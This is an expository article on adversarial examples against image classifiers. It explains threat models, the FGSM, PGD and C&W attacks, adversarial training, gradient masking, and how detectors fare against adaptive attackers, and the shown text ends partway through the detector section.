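# How adversarial training, logit pairing, convex-polytope training and adversarial detectors hold up against adaptive attacks

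## Adversarial examples, threat models and what an attack can show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An attacker takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and alters its pixels, by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it a different label. Two groups, one around Battista Biggio and one around Christian Szegedy, described such attacks on neural networks in 2013. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recounts coining the term while helping to write the Szegedy group's paper, and now prefers a broader definition that includes any input built to cause a mistake. Most defences for image classifiers address the narrower definition,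 a small change to a real image.

Researchers have proposed many such defences since 2014. Some train the classifier on attacked images, and others train it so that its robustness can be proved. Others leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, which rejects inputs it judges to be adversarial. A claim that any of these defences works means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, either no experiment could refute the claim or a trivial experiment would.

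### How large a change counts as small

Most threat models for images limit how much an attacker may change an image x. The limit is the perturbation budget ε, measured by a chosen distance metric. An altered image x′ is adversarial if it lies within ε of x and the classifier misclassifies it. The definition assumes that such a small change preserves the true class, so the original label still applies and nobody has to inspect x′ to label it.

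The distance is usually an Lp norm. If δ is the change, with one entry δᵢ for each pixel value, then

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the Lp norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is their Euclidean length. As p approaches infinity, it becomes the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. L0, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many values changed. An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while an L0 budget allows complete changes to a few pixels.

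Scales cause more confusion than norms. Digital images usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most papers divide by 255 so that black is 0 and white is 1. On that scale, a budget of 0.3 is 76.5/255, almost a third of the way from black to white, and 8/255 is about 0.031. Some papers keep the 0–255 scale and write 8/255 as "ε = 8". L2 budgets need even more care. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) divides its L2 figures by the number of pixels, so its budget of 0.005 is not comparable with an ordinary Euclidean distance.

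Four datasets recur in this work.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, 32 × 32 pixels | 8/255 |
| SVHN | Colour photographs of house-number digits, 32 × 32 pixels | Varies |
| ImageNet | Larger photographs in 1,000 classes | 8/255 or 16/255 |

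The MNIST and CIFAR-10 budgets come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which used them for training and testing. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues use 8/255 as an example, while *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) used 16/255. The MNIST budget can be far larger because MNIST images are nearly pure black and white. People can often still read a digit under L∞ noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5 the attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, so robustness is impossible on any dataset.

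The choice of norm matters too. Goodfellow compared MNIST digits and found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in L2, while random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved another 4 by 4.8 and left it clearly a 4. An L2 budget large enough to allow that noise would also let an attacker turn a 4 into a 9. In L∞, the noise is the smaller change, at 0.3, while the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart.

Norm-bounded threat models do not describe real attackers very well. Goodfellow calls the norm-bounded setting a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness in this game does not carry over to realistic attacks, but they think a classifier that fails in the game will almost certainly fail outside it.

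### Why many small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that does not require a neural network. A linear classifier for MNIST multiplies each of the 784 pixels by a weight, adds up the products, and chooses between two classes by whether the total is above or below zero. Suppose some weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01, and ε is 0.1 in L∞.

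The attacker raises each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.1. (This example ignores that pixels already at pure black or white may have no room to move.) Each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, so all 784 together raise it by 0.784. An image that scored −0.5 now scores +0.284 and changes class, even though no pixel has changed by more than 0.1.

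Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides the direction for each pixel, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is √784 × 0.001 = 0.028, a twenty-eighth of what the attacker achieves. In general the attacker shifts the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. The L∞ size of the change stays at ε however large n becomes. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so with the same weights and budget its score would move by about 268.

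Linearity explains adversarial examples in a linear classifier, but whether it explains the failures of deep networks is less settled. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested piecewise-linear networks and found that an image and its adversarial counterpart lay on different linear pieces. The path between them also crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image. However, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found that the score for the attacker's chosen class changed almost linearly from the image to the adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both findings can hold, because many short linear pieces can add up to a nearly straight slope that an attacker can follow.

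### Three attacks

A network gives each class i a score Z(x)ᵢ, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the network does on image x with true class y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to y. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker uses the same method but holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. These rates of change form the input gradient, ∇ₓL.

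The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

FGSM moves each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear two-class model, this is exactly the attack worked out above, and no L∞ attack of the same size can do better. Goodfellow and colleagues ran it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s and had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified test images) of 98.4%. At an L∞ budget of 0.25, its accuracy fell to 1%. On a deep network, FGSM only approximates the strongest attack, because the slope of the loss may change between the starting image and a point ε away.

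Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each. The attack begins at a random point x₀ within the budget and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

α is the step size, and Proj clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from black to white. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3; on CIFAR-10, they trained with seven steps of 2/255 and ε = 8/255. Because the search can get stuck, an attacker may use random restarts, running it again from new starting points and keeping the best result.

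FGSM and PGD fix the budget and push the loss as high as they can. The C&W attack, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2016, looks instead for the smallest change that produces the error. Its L2 version picks a target class t and minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is positive while another class is ahead and negative once the target wins. The confidence setting κ sets the largest winning margin that the attack's objective rewards. With κ = 0, the attack stops at an image that the network only just assigns to the target, while with κ = 50 it continues until the target's logit leads by 50.

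The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and a binary search finds a value that achieves both. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which can take any value. With randomly chosen targets, Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every test image, at an average L2 distance of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. The attack gives a distance for each image, and one can compare the results with a budget ε by counting the images whose distance falls below it.

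### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker chose, as when an intruder must pass for a specific employee. Targeted attacks are harder, and their success is also more informative on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only make the classifier confuse a German shepherd with a Doberman, an error that Athalye and colleagues point out may mean little.

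For defences the ranking is reversed. A defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks, as Engstrom and colleagues stress. If an attacker tries and fails to make an ImageNet classifier call the German shepherd a teapot, the classifier may still have called it a Doberman, or any of 997 other wrong things. To resist untargeted attacks, a defence must rule out all 999 wrong answers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting custom, in which papers that propose attacks use targeted ones and papers that propose defences test against untargeted ones.

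Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights and how the defence works. A grey-box attacker knows the classifier but not the defence's parameters. A black-box attacker knows no parameters, though many threat models allow the attacker to submit images and see the outputs. Usage varies, so each paper's definitions need checking. For example, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, uses "grey-box" for any limited knowledge, such as knowledge of the training data.

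*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) uses a parallel scale for detectors. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists.

Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should assume a fully informed attacker. They borrow the rule from cryptography, where the method is public and only the key is secret. Defenders may also keep a secret, as long as they can replace it easily and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

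*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a static adversary, who runs existing attacks without regard to the defence, from an adaptive one, who designs the attack around it. Against a detector, for instance, an adaptive attacker can add a term to the loss that penalises detection, and so search for images that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. Goodfellow describes the difference as a question of who moves first. A defender who has already seen the attack can train on it and usually wins, but winning becomes extremely difficult when the attacker moves second, as happens when a defence is in public use.

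### Upper and lower limits

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a named attack. A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, but when an attack fails, a better one may still find an adversarial example for that image. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness. Certified accuracy, the share of images for which a proof rules out every adversarial example within the budget, is a lower bound. The bounds are reversed in papers that count errors, so *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) treats any attack as a lower bound on risk.

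Checking every altered version of an image would settle whether any of them fools the model, but there are too many to check. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions of one image. Proofs of robustness are also limited, because they cover only the particular images tested.

A weak attack thus makes a defence look stronger than it is. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. At a budget of 0.3, the accuracy of their MNIST network fell from 95.6% under FGSM to 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. They also point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.7. No classifier can truly be that robust,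 because a budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn every image the same flat grey. Using several attacks gives a tighter upper limit on robust accuracy, provided the tester counts an image as robust only when all of them fail on it. The later standard suite AutoAttack adopted this rule.

Some defences unintentionally mask gradients, which means they make the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one, appeared to cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found in 2016 that it had inflated the logits roughly a hundredfold, so that softmax saturated and the computer rounded the gradient to zero. Their attack used the logits directly and succeeded on every image. Attackers can also get around masking with BPDA, which substitutes a usable gradient for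 a missing one; EOT, which averages over a defence's randomness; and SPSA, which does not use the model's gradients.

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that those made on one model also fool another, even when the two have different architectures and training data. An attacker without access to the target can therefore train a substitute, attack that, and use the resulting examples on the target. Raising κ in the C&W attack makes its examples transfer more often, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review. The choice of substitute also matters a good deal. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Seven-step PGD reduced this to 50.0% when run on the network itself, to 64.2% when the examples were made on a separately trained copy, and only to 86.0% when they were made on an ordinarily trained copy.

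## Adversarial training from one-step to iterative attacks, 2014 to 2017

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while a network is learning, and teaches the network to give them the label of the original image. Szegedy's group tried it in 2013, but their attack needed so much computation that they could not experiment much. FGSM needs only one gradient per image, which made the method practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of two losses, one for the clean image and one for its FGSM counterpart:

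½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y)

They recomputed the attacked images throughout training because the weights kept changing. On MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.25, a network trained only on clean images had 10.6% accuracy under FGSM. Adversarial training raised this to 82.1% and, in their experiments, slightly improved clean accuracy. Training on images with random noise of fixed size added to or subtracted from each pixel gave only 13.8% accuracy under FGSM. Random changes mostly cancel out, as in the linear example above, so noisy images rarely expose a network's weaknesses.

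These tests used the same attack as the training, however, and they left open how the network would fare against a stronger one.

### Why one-step training failed

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied one-step adversarial training to ImageNet, using a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. At an L∞ budget of 16/255, adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When they ran the same attack in 20 small steps, accuracy was 1.5% with adversarial training and 0.7% without it. Even at a budget of 2/255, adversarial training raised accuracy under the 20-step attack only from 23.3% to 29.1%.

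Some of the apparent robustness to FGSM came from an effect that Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. A network they trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 76.6% of clean ImageNet images but 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by 8/255, although an attack should not make images easier to classify. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the step is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from the altered pixels. The effect disappeared with one-step attacks that do not need the true label, so Kurakin and colleagues advised testers to compute the step from the network's own prediction instead.

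*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack had no access to the true label, so withholding the label may not always prevent it. After one-step training, the gradients at a clean image and at its FGSM counterpart were slightly negatively correlated at some perturbation budgets. A step along the clean image's gradient could then lower the loss instead of raising it.

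*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gave a more general explanation, a form of gradient masking. Training against a one-step attack rewards a network for having a low loss on the images the attack produces. Two solutions score equally well in training. The network can become robust, so that no image within the budget has a high loss, or it can bend its loss surface sharply near each training image, so that the gradient there points in an unhelpful direction and the attack produces harmless images.

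Their tests showed that training had led Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network to the second solution. The one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training had made the gradients larger on average. At an L∞ budget of 16/256, the network's accuracy was 73.4% under the one-step attack on itself, but 63.7% when the examples came from a different, undefended network. An attacker who can see the weights should not do worse than one who cannot, so this pattern is a sign of masking.

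Tramèr and colleagues then found a way around the masking that took little computation. They used half the perturbation budget for a random step, to leave the sharply curved region, and computed the gradient from there. This attack reduced accuracy to 35.2%. Taking two gradient steps from the original image reduced it only to 41.7%, so a random first step worked better than following the gradient at that image. The masking develops during training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked a CIFAR-10 network through FGSM training and found that FGSM at first raised the loss about as much as PGD did, but later raised it much less.

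An MNIST network trained with the random step added to the attack was more than 90% accurate under the randomised one-step attack but only 18.0% accurate under 20-step PGD. Tramèr and colleagues had more success with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of its adversarial examples from other networks with fixed weights. The network in training cannot weaken those examples by changing its own loss surface. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 16/256, this raised one network's accuracy under the worst of their transfer attacks from 65.5% to 73.0%, but white-box iterative attacks still defeated it.

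### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues began from a statement of what a robust classifier should achieve. If θ stands for the network's weights, the aim is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that raises the loss on an image the most. The outer minimisation finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the worst-case loss for an image is low enough, no change within the budget can cause an error on it. FGSM training fits the same formula but estimates the inner maximum crudely, with a single step. Mądry and colleagues replaced that step with PGD.

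One training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within 8/255 of the original in L∞.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps of 2/255 on each image to raise its loss.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels, and find its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, then move on to the next batch.

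The loss does not include the clean images. The attack needs no restarts during training because it starts from a new random point each time an image is reused.

Kurakin and colleagues had already tried training on iterative attacks for ImageNet but saw no benefit, and they thought their networks might have been too small. Their attack also started from the clean image. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) attribute part of the later success of iterative adversarial training to the random starting point, which makes the attack stronger.

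### Which gradient to follow

The third and fourth steps above treat the attacked image as fixed, but the worst change to an image depends on the weights, so it will be different after the update. It is therefore not obvious that the update lowers the worst-case loss, since it could lower the loss only at a point the attacker will no longer choose.

Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, addresses this. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any allowed change to an image can produce. If a single change δ* produces that highest loss, then

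∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient computed at the worst-case image. A tiny change in the weights may shift that image slightly, but near a maximum the shift has almost no effect on the loss, so only the direct effect of the weights remains.

The theorem requires a loss that varies smoothly with the weights. Real networks do not meet this condition because common components such as ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink.

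The theorem also requires the true maximum, and PGD finds only local ones. They argue that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update still helps against an attacker confined to that region, but this is a much weaker guarantee. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general version of the theorem that allows functions with kinks but still needs at least one true maximiser. Without one, the computed direction may be useless, and in one example it is zero, so training stops.

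Another difficulty arises when several changes to an image tie for the highest loss. Suppose that two changes give losses of 1 + 2a + b and 1 − a + b, where the weights a and b both start at 0, so both losses start at 1. The gradient of the first is (2, 1), so a training step based on it might move the weights to a = −0.2 and b = −0.1. The first loss drops to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.1, raising the worst-case loss. Lowering b alone would have reduced both losses.

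Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the gradient at any one maximiser gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts their method to text, explains that the right direction depends on all the maximisers. On CIFAR-10, a method that takes several maximisers into account gained robustness faster early in training. But Latorre and colleagues found that ordinary PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common design, and said that current theory could not explain why.

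The case for PGD training is mainly empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proved that alternating between the best attack and the best response to it may never converge, even for a linear classifier.

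### The evidence from 2017

PGD training can work only if PGD comes close to the inner maximum. To test whether it does, Mądry and colleagues took five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. PGD was reaching many separate local maxima with similar losses, since the end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget and lay in nearly perpendicular directions from one another.

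Network size also mattered. On MNIST, very small networks trained against PGD at 0.3 learned to give every image the same label, although they could learn the digits well from clean images. The CIFAR-10 experiments compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The table gives accuracies at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
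|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Both FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, but both misclassified every image under PGD. FGSM training can work reasonably well with smaller perturbation budgets, because the loss is closer to linear over a short distance. In the PGD-trained networks, extra width added 7.9 percentage points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points under 20-step PGD, so it mainly recovered accuracy lost to adversarial training.

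The MNIST results were far better. At a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. The PGD-trained network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack. No transfer attack brought it below 95.4%. Transfer attacks also did less damage than white-box PGD on CIFAR-10.

Mądry and colleagues also invited others to attack their networks. They published the training code and architecture but kept the weights secret, so entrants had to rely on transfer attacks. The *mnist challenge* (2017) was meant to run for two months, but the organisers extended it to 15 October 2017 and released the weights a few days later. The *cifar10 challenge* (2017) closed its black-box round and released its weights on 10 December. Both challenges then moved on to white-box attacks, with the MNIST challenge accepting entries until May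 2022. Publishing the weights let anyone check the claims directly. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested published defences in 2018, PGD training was the only one of its kind they could not break.

### Whether PGD stands in for all first-order attacks

A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would find points with much higher loss than PGD does, so that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all of them. They compared this to cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power. However, cryptographers usually rely on problems that people have failed to solve efficiently after decades of study. The evidence for the PGD conjecture was the clustering of losses and the failure of a few other attacks.

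Those other attacks were closely related to PGD. The one based on Carlini and Wagner's work, for example, was PGD with a different loss function, rather than their original search for the smallest change. On MNIST at 0.3, it left 94.0% accuracy, against 93.2% for PGD with the same 40 steps and single start. This comparison tested whether the choice of loss mattered, but gave little evidence about methods that search differently.

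PGD runs that reach similar losses can still differ in whether they fool the network, because a small difference in loss can decide whether an image near a class boundary is misclassified. Extra steps and restarts lowered the MNIST network's accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%, so a single run of PGD was not the strongest possible first-order attack. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their restarts could have missed isolated points with much higher loss.

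The conjecture also does not cover attackers who do not rely on gradients, or who may make changes outside the trained budget. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once the L∞ budget went slightly above 0.3.

### Attacks outside the trained budget

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, argued that the challenge's L∞ limit was unrealistic and attacked the MNIST network without it. They used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds an L1 term to the C&W attack and minimises

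c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The L1 term favours changes to fewer pixels, even if some of those changes are large. Sharma and Chen made their examples on three undefended networks and transferred them to the defended one. Untargeted EAD succeeded on 94.5% of 1,000 test images with the confidence setting κ at 30, and on 99.6% with κ at 50. At κ = 50, the average L1 size of the changes was 57.7. PGD needed an L∞ budget of 0.8 to do as well, and its changes had an average L1 size of 270.5.

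Whether these changes are small is debatable. At κ = 30 the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.97, almost the full range from black to white, and the average L2 distance was 4.19. The 4 and the 9 compared earlier were less than 4.19 apart, so we cannot tell from distance alone whether the altered images still depict the same digit. Sharma and Chen judge the distortion to be minimal based on how the images look. But the untargeted examples they show use κ = 10, where the attack succeeded on only 39.9% of images.

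They also tried to train the MNIST network against larger L∞ budgets. At 0.3 their version reached 91.1% accuracy under PGD, but at 0.4 both its clean and its robust accuracy fell to 11.35%. That is the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, which suggests the network classified every image as a 1.

Tramèr and colleagues lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network with an attack much more constrained than EAD. They rotated each MNIST digit by 20° and then ran an iterative L∞ attack with the usual budget of 0.3. Accuracy fell to 65%, although rotation alone left it above 95%. When they also flipped five random pixels in each image, accuracy fell below 50%.

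The way the MNIST network achieved its robustness helps to explain these results. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter thresholds individual pixels instead of detecting shapes. It computes ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel, which is zero for every pixel below a cut-off. If an attacker brightens a black pixel by 0.3 and it stays below the cut-off, the change has no effect on the rest of the network. The network learned this thresholding during training without being designed to do it.

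MNIST is unusually well suited to defenses that round each pixel to black or white. Tramèr and colleagues found that more than 80% of the pixels in an average image are already fully black or fully white, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can therefore change at most about 6% of the pixels after rounding. They added this rounding step to an ordinary network and, without adversarial training, measured an accuracy of at least 88.6% under a white-box iterative attack. The high MNIST scores therefore depend a good deal on the dataset. Pixels in natural photographs are not concentrated at black and white in this way, which is consistent with the much lower scores on CIFAR-10.

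Thresholding offers little protection against attacks such as EAD, which can push a few pixels past the cut-off. It may also have made the original paper's MNIST network look more robust in L2 than it was. The network kept quite good accuracy under PGD at an L2 budget of 4.5, but a pixel below every cut-off has a gradient of zero, so PGD has nothing to follow even when a larger change to that pixel would affect the output.

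These attacks are consistent with what Mądry and colleagues claimed. They defined robustness relative to a stated set of allowed changes, chose L∞ for their experiments, and left better measures of visual similarity to future research. Goodfellow defends L∞ for MNIST on the grounds that it stops an attacker from erasing or drawing part of a digit by concentrating the change on a few pixels. But the attacks show that the robustness achieved was narrow, since rotating a digit by 20° does not change which digit it is. One could add rotations and flipped pixels to the training attack, but Tramèr and colleagues doubted whether anyone could list every kind of change that matters.

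### What it costs

Ordinary training computes one gradient for each batch. PGD training computes one for each attack step and then another to update the weights. Kannan and colleagues estimate that this multiplies training time by roughly the number of attack steps. By that estimate, the CIFAR-10 recipe takes about seven times as long as ordinary training, and the MNIST recipe about 40 times as long.

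The extra computation in PGD training matters little for MNIST, where ordinary training is quick, but much more for ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues' PGD training run on ImageNet, which used batches of mixed clean and attacked images, took about six days on 53 workers with one graphics processor each. FGSM training needs only two gradients per batch, and this saving later led researchers to look for ways to make one-step training work after all.

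## Detectors and MagNet against informed attackers, 2017

In 2016 and early 2017, before PGD training, no defence could reliably classify adversarial examples correctly, so several groups set the easier goal of detecting them. A detector can reject an attacked image without identifying what it shows, and the wider system can then fall back on something safer. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, give the example of a face-recognition system that asks a person to check an identity.

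Researchers also had reasons to expect attacked images to differ measurably from natural ones, even if people could not see the difference. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training images, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. With enough samples, a statistical test can find any difference between two distributions. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reasoned that natural images probably occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values, and that a change that means nothing to a person should push an image off that surface.

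Neither argument shows how large the difference is for a single image, or whether an attacker who knows about the detector can shrink it. Later theoretical work linked how hard it is to detect adversarial examples to how hard it is to classify them correctly.

### What the detectors measured

In May 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection schemes from seven papers. Three of the schemes trained a network on attacked images. Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class to an MNIST classifier and trained it to assign adversarial examples to that class. The new class caught 99.9% of FGSM images at an L∞ budget of 0.3, and 83.8% of images from JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time. Gong and colleagues built a separate network to tell attacked images from clean ones. Metzen and colleagues attached a small network to an inner layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. On an even mix of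 clean and attacked images, the small network was more than 90% accurate for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 10%.

Another three used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much a dataset's images vary along them. Hendrycks and Gimpel, in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), found that adversarial images had unusually varied coefficients on the lowest-ranked directions, and used that variance to detect them. Li and Li applied the analysis to a network's inner layers. Bhagoji and colleagues reduced each image to its coefficients on the top-ranked directions before classifying it, so that an attacker could not use the others.

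Two schemes compared distributions. Grosse and colleagues used a statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy to compare whole batches of images, and on MNIST they needed only 50 FGSM images to detect an attack. Feinman and colleagues scored images one at a time, by the density of training examples around them. Let φ(x) be the output of the network's last hidden layer, t the class that the network gives to x, and Xₜ the training images of that class. The score is

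K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²), summed over the images s in Xₜ

A training image adds almost 1 to the sum if its features nearly match those of x, and almost nothing if they are far away. The constant σ sets what counts as far. A low score means x does not resemble the training images of its supposed class.

The last two schemes changed the network or the image and looked at the effect. Li and Li blurred each image by averaging over 3 × 3 blocks of pixels. Feinman and colleagues used dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units during training, and left it on afterwards. They ran each image through the network many times and measured how much the output probabilities varied:

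U(x) = average of ‖F(x)‖² − ‖average of F(x)‖²

If every run gives the same output, U is 0. If half the runs give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so U is 0.5. Feinman and colleagues combined this measure with the density score. On MNIST, the combined detector had a 92.6% chance of ranking a randomly chosen adversarial example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean or noisy image.

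Most of these tests used static attacks, but Metzen and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew their detector and followed a weighted mix of the classifier's gradient and the detector's. With an L∞ budget of only 1/255 on CIFAR-10, this attacker cut the classifier's accuracy to below 30% and the detector's to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Training the detector on such attacks brought its accuracy back above 70%.

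### Making one network out of two

The C&W attack needs a single set of logits to work on, while a classifier with a detector has two separate outputs. Carlini and Wagner combined them. Let Z(x) be the classifier's logits for its N classes and D(x) the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector judges x to be adversarial. They defined a new network G with one extra class:

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes

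G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · max Z(x)

If D(x) is positive, the last score is larger than every ordinary logit, so G assigns the image to the extra "adversarial" class. If D(x) is negative, the last score is below the largest ordinary logit, so G gives the same answer as the classifier. Both results require the largest ordinary logit to be positive. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog, and an attacker wants it to label a cat as a dog.

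| Image | Cat | Dog | D | "Adversarial" score | Output of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 5 | 2 | −2 | −1 × 5 = −5 | Cat |
| After an attack on the classifier alone | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 × 4 = 10 | Adversarial |
| After an attack on G | 3 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | Dog |

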